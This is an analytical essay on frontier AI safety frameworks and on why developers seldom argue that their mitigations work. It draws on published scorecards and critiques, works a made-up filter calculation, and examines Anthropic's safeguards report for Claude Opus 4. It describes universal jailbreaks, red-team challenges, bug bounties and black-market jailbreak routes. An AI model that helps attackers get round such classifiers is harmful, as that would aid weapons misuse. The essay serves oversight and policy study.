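# Why frontier AI developers state mitigations without arguing that they work

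## What an argument that a mitigation works would contain

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy that sets out how a company building the most capable AI models identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from them. These are mainly the use of a model to make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over the model. There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic harm. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, set it at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs and call the figure somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense in its own framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

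Most frameworks have the same basic structure. The company names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which it must strengthen its protections, and tests its models against them. For example, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. The company then lists mitigations, which are measures meant to lower the risk. These include training the model to refuse, running a classifier (a separate model that blocks harmful requests or answers), restricting who has access, and guarding the model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run without any of the other protections.

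An efficacy argument is the stated reasoning and evidence that connect a mitigation to the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. Without one, a list of mitigations gives no reason to believe that they are enough. Published frameworks seldom contain such an argument, which is one reason twelve of them received a median score of 18% in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

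### Frameworks, system cards and Risk Reports

METR, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, proposed the idea of such a framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in this first framework Anthropic defined levels of capability, listed the mitigations it would need at each level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

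A summit in Seoul that same May made frameworks common. The UK government announced there that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve published frameworks.

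The voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as held in AGORA's public archive, commits signatories to consider the efficacy of their mitigations when they assess risk, to explain how they chose their risk thresholds, and to set out how mitigations will keep risk within them. Signatories also undertake to continue developing or deploying a model only if they judge that residual risk, the risk that remains once mitigations are in place, is below the threshold. A company that did all of this would have most of an argument that its mitigations work, but it is less clear whether it would have to show that argument to anyone. Signatories must be transparent with the public except where this would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases, they should still share the details with trusted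 bodies such as their home governments.

A framework is general and covers models that the company has not yet built, so readers would not expect it to include test results for a particular filter. Those belong in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a particular model to describe its test results and safeguards. But a system card covers only one model at the time of its release, and it can record that the model is dangerous without showing whether the company's protections as a whole are good enough.

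Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a third kind of document, a Risk Report, every three to six months. It covers all the company's publicly deployed models and the riskier of those it runs only internally. In it, the company must describe its mitigations, discuss how effective they are, analyse the remaining risk from each threat, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), states that it differs from the company's system cards by treating capabilities and mitigations together, for the company's activities as a whole. Of the three kinds of document, the Risk Report has the stated purpose closest to an argument that mitigations work.

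### The parts of the argument

The complete version of this argument is a safety case, a term used in aviation and nuclear engineering for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Stelling and colleagues list three ways to make one for an AI model: the model lacks the dangerous capability, mitigations prevent a capable model from causing harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Only the second requires an argument that the mitigations work. While models were weak, a developer could argue that its model lacked the dangerous capability and just list its mitigations. This became harder in 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would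 help someone make a biological weapon. From then on, the case for safety against that threat depended largely on the safeguards.

An argument that a mitigation works begins with a description of the threat: who is trying to do what, with which resources, and how the model would help them. These details matter because a filter that stops two students with a laptop may only delay a funded team of recent PhDs.

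The argument also needs to state how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues ask for a probability and a severity of harm, because a company that never states an acceptable level still sets one through the mitigations it chooses, and outsiders then have no stated level to examine. No common standard exists, so each developer sets its own. The developer also has to say whether it is counting absolute risk or marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what competitors' models and other tools already pose. This choice can decide whether the risk is judged acceptable, since a model with an unreliable filter adds little marginal risk if rivals' models have no filter. Anthropic commits to discussing both in its Risk Reports.

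The argument would next state a safeguard threshold, the level of performance that the mitigation must reach. This threshold is paired with the capability threshold, so that what the model can do determines how much the filter must stop. Stelling and colleagues add that the company should derive both thresholds from a model of the risk, so that a reader can see why a filter that meets its threshold brings residual risk below the acceptable level, with some margin for surprises. Without that derivation, a reader can't tell why a requirement such as "the filter must stop 99%" would be enough.

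Test evidence then has to show that the mitigation reaches the threshold. Alaga and colleagues rank controlled experiments and relevant case studies above agreement among experts, who may share a bias. The usual evidence for a filter comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to get past it, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for getting past it.

The assumptions state what must hold for test results to carry over to real use. One that is easy to overlook is coverage, since a test of a filter is evidence only about the traffic that passes through it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic deployed its first models with blocking classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors until April 2026, a lapse that the company disclosed in its own Risk Report. The lapse does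 not show that any contractor misused a model.

The last part is the inference to residual risk, which combines all the other parts and compares the result with the acceptable level. A reader can usefully disagree here, for example by accepting the tests but rejecting an assumption, or by accepting both but finding the tolerated risk too high. Alaga and colleagues ask for much the same thing when they call for "causal pathways", which are clear, logically consistent links from the components of a framework to its aim of keeping risk acceptable.

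### An illustrative filter

The numbers that follow are invented, and describe no real product. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its model and the filter stops 99% of harmful requests. Suppose also that attempts are independent, so that each has the same 1% chance of getting through whatever happened before. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which for 100 attempts comes to 63%. A patient attacker with an afternoon to spare is more likely than not to get an answer.

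Now suppose the company closes an account after five harmful attempts. The chance of a success per account is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, so an attacker needs about 20 accounts on average (1/0.049). The filter itself is no better than before, since twenty accounts with five attempts each still give him a hundred attempts and a 63% chance of success. How much the rule helps depends on how hard it is to open an account. If all he needs is a new email address, the rule is a nuisance. If the company checks identity documents and he can manage only three accounts, he has fifteen attempts and a 14% chance.

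So the argument is missing the cost of an account and the source of the 99% figure. A filter may stop 99% of the crude requests in a test set but far fewer of those a skilled person writes. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who had ten tries at prompt injection, a technique for slipping instructions past a model's safeguards, still succeeded about half the time against models released up to July 2025. If those tries were independent, each had a nearly 7% chance of success. That figure is for a different attack and can't simply be applied here, but if the filter let requests through at that rate, the man with three accounts would have a 65% chance instead of 14%.

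It is doubtful that attempts are independent, and the dependence could raise or lower an attacker's chance of success. An attacker learns from refusals and may find a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that raises the chance of success per attempt to nearly 100% for him and everyone he shares it with. But the 1% of requests that get through may be odd borderline ones that are no use to someone building a weapon, so a hundred attempts at the dangerous question could all fail.

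The argument would also address how much a successful attempt helps the attacker. One answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. If he needs ten separate answers, he needs about a thousand attempts and 200 accounts on average, which makes detection much more likely. The argument should also cover whether the answers contain anything he couldn't find in a textbook, how many such attackers there are, and whether they can avoid the filter altogether by stealing the weights or using a competitor's model.

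With this information, the company could finish the argument. Suppose that ten people a year make a serious attempt, that each can open three accounts, that a single answer is enough, and that the answer turns a failed plot into a catastrophe for one in a thousand of those who get it. The residual risk is 10 × 0.14 × 0.001, or one catastrophe in about 700 years. If each person can open twenty accounts, it is one in about 160 years. A company that had set its limit at one in 500 years could release the model if each person can open three accounts but not if each can open twenty, even though the filter and the test result are the same.

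"We use filters" is true in both situations. It would also be true of a filter that stopped 50% of requests, and would become false only if the developer switched the filter off. "Our filter stops 99% of harmful requests" is better because someone can test it, but it is still a claim about the filter, not the risk. Real estimates of the number of attackers or the value of an answer would be far rougher than the ones above, and a developer might reasonably prefer ranges or a worst case to a single figure. An efficacy argument can still work with rough estimates, but it has to include the steps, because without them a reader cannot tell whether the company has considered the price of an account at all.

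### Five explanations and the checks on them

A developer that lists a filter without arguing that it works may be unable to make the argument, may have an argument but decline to publish it, or may have had no reason to produce one.

Of the five explanations, only immature science implies that developers cannot make the argument, because researchers do not yet know how to measure mitigations well enough or how to estimate risk from the measurements. Confidentiality and legal exposure would explain why a developer has an argument but does not publish it. Publication would show attackers where the safeguards are weak or show rivals how they work, and a written claim that the risk is acceptable could become evidence against the company if the claim turned out to be wrong. The other two explanations, competition and the lack of regulation, concern motive. Making the argument takes staff time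 and causes delays that rivals can avoid, and Anthropic's policy describes safety across the industry as a collective action problem of this kind. A company can also release its model without proof that its mitigations work if no regulator requires it.

The explanations are grouped by main mechanism, but the groups overlap. Fear of a lawsuit can keep a company from writing the analysis in the first place, and competition is also a motive for secrecy. Several explanations can also be true at once. Weak science produces weak arguments, which are the riskiest for a lawyer to approve, and a company has less reason to pay for research that would improve the science if nobody demands an argument. Evidence for one explanation is therefore not evidence against the others, and it is more useful to ask how much each one explains.

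Comparing companies and kinds of mitigation can help explain why an argument is missing. Companies at a similar level of capability can draw on much the same published science, so if one publishes an argument and another does not, immature science cannot fully explain the difference. If the science is the obstacle, arguments should appear for filters, which testers can attack thousands of times, and be missing for measures against a model that hides its own aims. If secrecy is the obstacle, arguments should be missing where disclosure would help an attacker most, as with the protection of model weights.

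If developers leave out their reasoning to keep it secret, the private version of a document should contain the reasoning that the public version lacks. Comparing the two versions tests this explanation more directly, but outsiders can do so only where someone independent has read both. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave the redacted passages to METR and to an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Most published frameworks come with no such outside review of the developer's argument.

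The remaining comparison is between the periods before and after a legal requirement takes effect. If developers stayed silent because nobody required an argument, arguments should appear once a law requires them, mainly at the companies it covers. This comparison is the hardest to interpret because models grew more capable over the same months, which gave developers other reasons to write more. A law may also require companies only to describe their mitigations, in which case continued silence about whether they work would leave the explanation untested.

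## What the published frameworks argue and what they leave out

Alaga and colleagues wrote their 2024 rubric so that outsiders could grade safety frameworks. The first of its seven criteria, credibility, is close to a test for an efficacy argument. The grader judges how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it. Separate criteria cover whether the company will follow it. To judge credibility, the grader looks for causal pathways from the company's measures to acceptable risk, empirical evidence that the pathways hold, and experts who find them credible, and then gives a grade from A to F.

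A company can follow every recommended practice and still get a poor grade, because the practices may be too weak. Alaga and colleagues accept that the ideal framework might rule out training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. They insist on evidence because a framework without it may include measures that do nothing or make matters worse, while readers believe the risk is under control.

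Alaga and colleagues use a separate criterion, transparency, to assess whether a company gives its reasons, for example why it thinks certain measures are adequate for a given level of capability. The framework may contain this explanation or link to it, so a short framework that links to a good argument could satisfy this part of the rubric. Alaga and colleagues graded only invented frameworks, as an illustration.

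### How twelve real frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they based on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored three of the four areas, a second scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so readers who disagree can see where.

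Each criterion has seven possible scores. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it addresses it in part with few details, and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. "We will" earns more than "we may consider", because outsiders can hold a company only to the first. The best scores on the criteria closest to an efficacy argument were as follows.

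| What the company would have to show | Best score | Who achieved it | What earned the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures against misuse meet their threshold | 25% | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Describing tests, or committing to run them |
| Protection of model weights meets its threshold | 50% | Amazon | Using formal methods to verify some security measures |
| Measures against loss of control meet their threshold | 50% | OpenAI | Listing properties that such measures should secure |
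| An outside party verifies the measures against misuse | 25% | G42, OpenAI | Describing an external check that the company may choose to run |
| Safeguards against misuse have a numerical threshold | 10% or less | No company scored higher | |
| Capability and safeguard thresholds together keep risk tolerable | 50% | Google DeepMind | Giving reasons that link levels of security to threats |

Six companies earned 25% for measures against misuse, none by showing that a measure works. Anthropic and Meta committed to stress-testing their safeguards, though Meta only for models it was not considering for external release. Amazon and Microsoft promised to evaluate their models again with the safeguards switched on. OpenAI listed assessments it might carry out but did not commit to them. A company could carry out all of these plans to gather evidence and find that its safeguards fail.

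Timing is a weaker explanation for the lack of numerical thresholds, because a company could set one before it has built the filter. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed. Companies instead describe what they want in words. OpenAI scored highest on such thresholds, at 75%, because it names three aims: resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring that detects harmful use, and access limited to vetted users. Meta scored 10% for committing to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate".

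Of the twelve, Google DeepMind came closest to the inference that an efficacy argument needs, scoring 50% for its paired thresholds. The company reasons that it should strengthen security considerably for a model able to speed up AI research, because a thief could use that model to build still more powerful ones. This explains why such a model needs more protection than a weaker one, but it doesn't establish that the recommended protection would be enough.

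To show that its mitigations are sufficient, a company would first have to say how much risk it accepts, and none of the twelve companies expressed this as a probability together with a severity. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Even a reader who knew exactly how well OpenAI's filters performed would have no figure to compare the remaining risk with.

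Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and the overall scores are low partly because the field is young. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would still score only 25% on proof that measures against misuse are sufficient, and no more than 10% on numerical thresholds for those measures. None of the twelve frameworks contained a full argument that the other companies could have copied.

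Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than it documents. They point to xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card) although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company that documents little from a careless one. Stelling and colleagues still give lower scores to companies that document little, because they chose criteria that they think companies ought to document in public. They also scored whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one, so a company could score well with a capability threshold set too high to catch anything. The possible gap between documents and practice matters more here, because the scores are good evidence that the frameworks don't argue that their mitigations work, but weak evidence about whether anyone inside the companies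 has made that argument.

### The charge that developers do not show their work

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, judged five frameworks more harshly. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. They argue that a company that believes the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low should quantify that belief where others can criticise it. They want each company to estimate its chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, of failing to detect one, and of having no adequate mitigation, as well as the risk left over after all of its mitigations. None of the five companies stated an acceptable level of residual risk or described a process for estimating it.

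Part of their case is a comparison with older industries. They say oil companies keep formal records of known risks, and that management has either explicitly accepted each one or adopted a plan to reduce it. Incident investigators then try to add unrecorded risks to these records. AI companies also list risks, but Collman and colleagues object that listing a mitigation beside each threat doesn't show the total risk. An adaptive attacker looks for routes the defence doesn't cover, so a defence that covers 99% of the possible routes may fail almost every time.

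They also rewrite the companies' sentences to add words they think are missing. Google DeepMind described its approach to models that pose risks of severe harm through misuse, and they change this to models that "we assess to" pose such risks. The change matters because, under most frameworks, a company strengthens its safeguards when its tests detect a dangerous capability. Tests show the least that a model can do, and if they miss the capability, the company never switches on the stronger filter. An argument that the mitigation works therefore has to show that the tests would detect the capability, as well as that the filter is effective.

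Collman and colleagues' best example comes from the version of Anthropic's policy that was current in March 2025. In it, Anthropic committed to making a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. The same policy left out highly persuasive AI, saying that researchers did not yet understand that capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a supported claim that the risk is below some stated percentage would justify leaving it out, but a lack of understanding does not. Their logic is right, because not understanding a risk may excuse a company from having a detailed plan but can't support the claim that the risk is small.

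One objection to publishing risk estimates is that they would be little better than guesses and that critics would attack them. Collman and colleagues reply that inviting criticism is largely the purpose of publishing. They cite NASA, which publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt, and they accept that an estimate for a poorly understood risk should be very uncertain. The comparison is limited, because engineers can test a rocket's components many times, while there is no record of AI-enabled pandemics to count. A figure for an AI model would mostly reflect someone's judgement, but readers could at least see whether that judgement was one in a hundred or one in a million.

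Collman and colleagues go further and suspect a motive. They think an honest estimate would show that the risk is unacceptable, which gives companies a strong incentive not to make one. The frameworks don't show whether this is the motive, because a company that couldn't produce an estimate would publish much the same document as one that had produced an alarming estimate and kept it quiet. The narrower charge, that the companies haven't shown how much risk they accept or why their measures would keep risk within that level, doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. Stelling and colleagues reached the same finding with a different method.

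### Five frameworks compared

Both critiques are partly out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Collman and colleagues read OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, which version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* has since replaced. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

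The table below compares Anthropic's current policy and version 2 of OpenAI's framework with the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which those companies may have revised since. The Google DeepMind quotation is from its February 2025 version, as Collman and colleagues reproduce it. The Meta and xAI quotations are from the collection that METR updated in December 2025. The rest of the entries for these three companies follows the scoring by Stelling and colleagues.

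| Company and version | In its own words | Names mitigations? | Measurable safeguard threshold? | Promises a later argument? | Argues sufficiency now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" | Yes | Only by comparison with its own first classifiers | Yes, in public Risk Reports | No |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "how we'll confirm internally and show externally that the safeguards are sufficient" | Yes, as potential safeguards | No, three aims in words | Yes, in Safeguards Reports | No |
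| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "only after the appropriate corporate governance body determines the safety case […] to be adequate" | Yes, as measures it may use | For protection of weights, not for misuse | Yes, in a safety case for internal approval | In part, with reasons for its security levels |
| Meta, 2025 | "cannot be mitigated, we will stop development" | Yes, but not by capability level | No, "moderate" risk is undefined | Promises stress tests for some models | No |
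| xAI, 2025 | "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize" | Yes, but not by capability level | Announces numbers, but scored 10% or less | Promises evaluation results | No |

xAI describes its framework as setting out quantitative thresholds, and METR notes that xAI relies on numerical benchmarks more than most developers do. Stelling and colleagues nevertheless gave the framework almost no credit for measurable safeguard thresholds. Even a clear number would not be enough for a reader to judge how much risk remains. xAI also says only that it "may" use its thresholds, which leaves it free not to.

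Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The current version separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the demand for "a strong argument" is among the recommendations. Anthropic expects to continuously meet the recommendation on non-novel chemical and biological weapons but doesn't guarantee that it will. It commits to the standard only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors do.

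The recommendation is more precise than any of the older frameworks about what a developer should argue. For models that could help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing the weights. This will probably require a strong case that attackers can't reliably keep getting around the safeguards. The recommendation does not define "strong" or "significantly". Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly over what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

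### Whether the argument belongs in another document

A developer could reply to all of these criticisms that a framework is a plan for models that don't exist yet, and that the argument that its mitigations work belongs in a later document about actual models. Alaga and colleagues allow for this by letting a company link to its reasons. The scores can't be used to refute this reply either, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately left out system cards and research papers. They regarded a system card as a record of what a company did once, and thought that counting everything would favour companies that publish a lot.

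Anthropic's experience gives the reply some support, since a list of controls written in 2023 could easily have committed the company to the wrong filter. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often and a predefined test might miss a new risk. It now also considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer should make.

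The reply works only if the company has promised the other document and that document has to contain the argument. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to meeting these conditions, since the company's policy requires them to discuss how effective the mitigations are and analyze the remaining risk. The policy does not require a safeguard threshold or a stated level of acceptable risk. Instead of stating an acceptable level, Anthropic has to explain why it believes the benefits justify the risk. That is a different comparison, because a large enough benefit could justify any level of risk.

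The policy is also loose about quality, since a "discussion" of effectiveness could be anything from a paragraph of reassurance to twenty pages of test results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy requires external review in only two cases. One is when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The other is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes part in its governance, asks for a review.

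According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI also plans to publish a Safeguards Report with every new model launch, describing its safety measures and assessing how effective they are. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". A Safeguards Report could therefore describe a filter's performance accurately without letting a reader tell whether the filter met the standard.

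As written, Google DeepMind's promise is the most demanding, because a safety case is by definition the complete argument. A corporate body must find it adequate before the company makes a model generally available. The clause requires internal approval but not publication, so Google DeepMind could keep its promise in full while outsiders saw only the list of mitigations. The question would then be why the company had not published an argument it already had. Meta's stress tests and xAI's evaluation results would supply evidence for an argument, but a promise of these is not a promise to draw a conclusion about the remaining risk. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, which shows that a promised document may not be published with the model.

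The promises about the risk that a model escapes human control are newer. Measures against this risk were the weakest area of risk treatment in the twelve frameworks, with a median score of 6%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for what OpenAI thinks developers should have to document before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

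OpenAI returned to the subject in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post about its safeguards from training through to deployment. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the safety-case process calls for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that OpenAI accepts slower releases to get it. This would be a real change, because a developer can use an argument made during training to stop a model before anyone depends on it. But as with Google DeepMind, requiring a safety case does not commit the company to publishing it.

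Even where a company has promised a good later document, the reply excuses only part of what is missing. A company needs a model before it can report test results, but it can set an acceptable level of risk beforehand. The company in the earlier illustration could have set its limit of one catastrophe in 500 years before it built any filter. It could also have explained in advance how it would calculate the performance the filter needed, and added the figures once it knew what the model could do. Anthropic's objection to fixed tests and fixed lists of controls does not apply to the limit or the method, since neither depends on which tests or controls the company ends up using.

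A company that states its limit only after it has the results can choose one that the results meet. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance gives outsiders a reference point for noticing when a company weakens its standards over time. Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful requests, but its developers had privately hoped for 99%. If the company had published the higher figure, it would have to delay the release or explain publicly why 90% was enough. If it had published only that it would use a filter, it could release the model on schedule without outsiders knowing that it had hoped for more.

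## Cases in which a developer published the argument

In May 2025, Anthropic published the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), in which the company argued that its mitigations for Claude Opus 4 were sufficient. Most frameworks only promise such a report. Anthropic had given the model stronger protections as a precaution, a decision it explained in a companion document, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, was Anthropic's name for the protections its policy required once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

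### The filter on Claude Opus 4

The policy required measures that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic concedes that this phrase allows several readings. It chose a qualitative one, under which it had to identify the most likely ways the model could help someone build such a weapon and put significant obstacles in their way. It rejected readings that would have required it to block every path, or the likely ones with certainty, because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefit. It also declined to estimate the probability of catastrophe, because there are no solid statistics to base an estimate on. Anthropic is therefore claiming that the safeguards meet a standard it both wrote and interpreted, and a reader could accept every test result and still think that "significant obstacles" is too low a bar.

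The argument depends on assumptions about the attacker. After consulting people with biosecurity experience at Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so getting a single question past the filter would help him little. He needs a universal jailbreak that doesn't make the answers much worse. Such jailbreaks were easy to find on the internet for most models of the time. Anthropic therefore treats publicly known universal jailbreaks as the main threat, and its safeguards are meant mainly to make them scarce.

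Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests and answers in real time, and slower, more powerful ones to search the traffic for jailbreaks that got through. It also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and retrains the real-time classifiers on what these efforts find.

The most informative evidence came from human attackers. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked participants to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the filter on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. After solving seven questions, they needed at least three more hours to solve the last. A grader also told participants how good their answers were,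 which a real attacker would not know. In an earlier study, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and none found a universal jailbreak that, on most of the questions, extracted about as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

Anthropic then ran automated tests, most of them on the classifiers it was preparing to release.

| What the filter faced | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions | Blocked 99.7% |
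| Bug-bounty attacks that had extracted at least half the detail an unguarded model gives | Blocked 98.3%, against 93.1% for an earlier system |
| Material from an internal trial related to planning a biological attack | Blocked 100% |
| VCT, a benchmark of virology questions | Blocked 72.3% |
| WMDP, a benchmark that stands in for more dangerous questions | Blocked 64.6% |
| Later red-team attacks, after retraining on variations of earlier ones | Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53% |

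The two low figures are expected, because both benchmarks leave out the most hazardous questions and a filter with a narrow target should let some of the remaining ones through. The last row supports the claim that Anthropic can repair the filter quickly. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the results with human red-teamers to the deployed product. The classifiers Anthropic deployed on Claude Opus 4 are smaller than the ones that held up against the red-teamers and have a lower target for wrongly refused requests, and Anthropic concedes that they may therefore be less robust. The public challenge also used questions about chemical weapons, whereas the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones. Anthropic relies on the automated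 tests to bridge this gap, because the new filter did better in them than an old one on the same attacks. This is reasonable but narrow evidence, since people had devised those attacks against an early version, and someone attacking the new filter would look for whatever it misses.

Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make the answers worse. Answers from successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions on a checklist of technical details, against 7.0 for the unguarded model. But Anthropic thinks the participants probably moved on as soon as they had a passing score. If so, much of the difference reflects when they stopped trying. The jailbroken answers scored higher on one question, 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic describes the unguarded model as consistently much better.

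The filter also blocks some legitimate requests. In the retraining experiment, the share of questions it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on GPQA-bio, a set of difficult but harmless biology questions. Blocking one in five questions would be a serious nuisance to a working biologist, though these questions are much closer to the filter's target than ordinary requests are. Anthropic expects wrong refusals to affect only a narrow range of traffic and lets vetted customers apply for exemptions. Wrong refusals matter to the argument because any company can block 100% of harmful requests by refusing everything. The 21.5% comes from a different test than the 99.7%, so a reader can't take it as the rate of wrong refusals that accompanied that result.

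Anthropic concludes from this that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak will generally be available on one day in five to ten, or less. This is the most useful claim in the report, because events could prove it wrong. How reassuring it is depends on whether an attacker needs prolonged help. At one day in ten, someone with three months to spend has nine days with a working jailbreak. The other 81 days are a real obstacle if he needs advice every time an experiment fails, but not if he can collect a complete plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. Anthropic raises this second possibility, says it has no confident view of how likely it is, and provisionally leaves it out of the main analysis.

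It then judges six other routes unlikely, including a jailbreak that the attacker finds himself, one that he buys on the black market, abuse of a vetted customer's exemption, and theft of the model weights. It argues in some detail that a black-market seller would need to find the jailbreak well before the bounty hunters did, and then sell it only to people who kept quiet. On theft, Anthropic cites its security controls but gives no test of them. Anthropic also keeps the details of its threat models internal. Even so, a reader can follow the argument from the attacker to the conclusion and see where to disagree. The argument doesn't state an acceptable level of risk, so it can't show that a jailbreak on one day in ten is rare enough.

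### The Risk Reports and the eleven-month gap

The Risk Reports apply this kind of reasoning to the whole company. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risks from sabotage by a model and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons of those kinds as low but with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, given these ratings and the other useful things it can do by staying in business at the frontier.

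Only some of the ratings depend on mitigations. For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic listed little mitigation beyond continued monitoring of the model's abilities and goals, and argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not cause the harm. For known weapons, it reused the structure of the 2025 argument, addressing publicly known universal jailbreaks first and then the other routes.

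That argument assumed that the filter would be switched on. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that a period in which the classifiers were down and harmful requests got answers would be worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was circulating. It expected such outages to be rare, and said that it tested whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. By then, the lapse was beginning on the platforms through which about 50,000 vetted contractors gave feedback on the models. A setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had switched off both the blocking and the logging there, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an account by the Russian technology site iXBT of the Risk Report that Anthropic published that August.

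The logging matters more to the argument than the length of the lapse. In 2025, Anthropic had relied on layered safeguards, with monitoring to catch what the real-time filter missed. On these platforms a single setting disabled both, so the traffic went unmonitored. An argument that multiplies the failure rates of two layers assumes they fail independently. If each layer fails one time in a hundred, independent layers both fail one time in ten thousand, but when one setting can disable both, the rate can be as high as one in a hundred.

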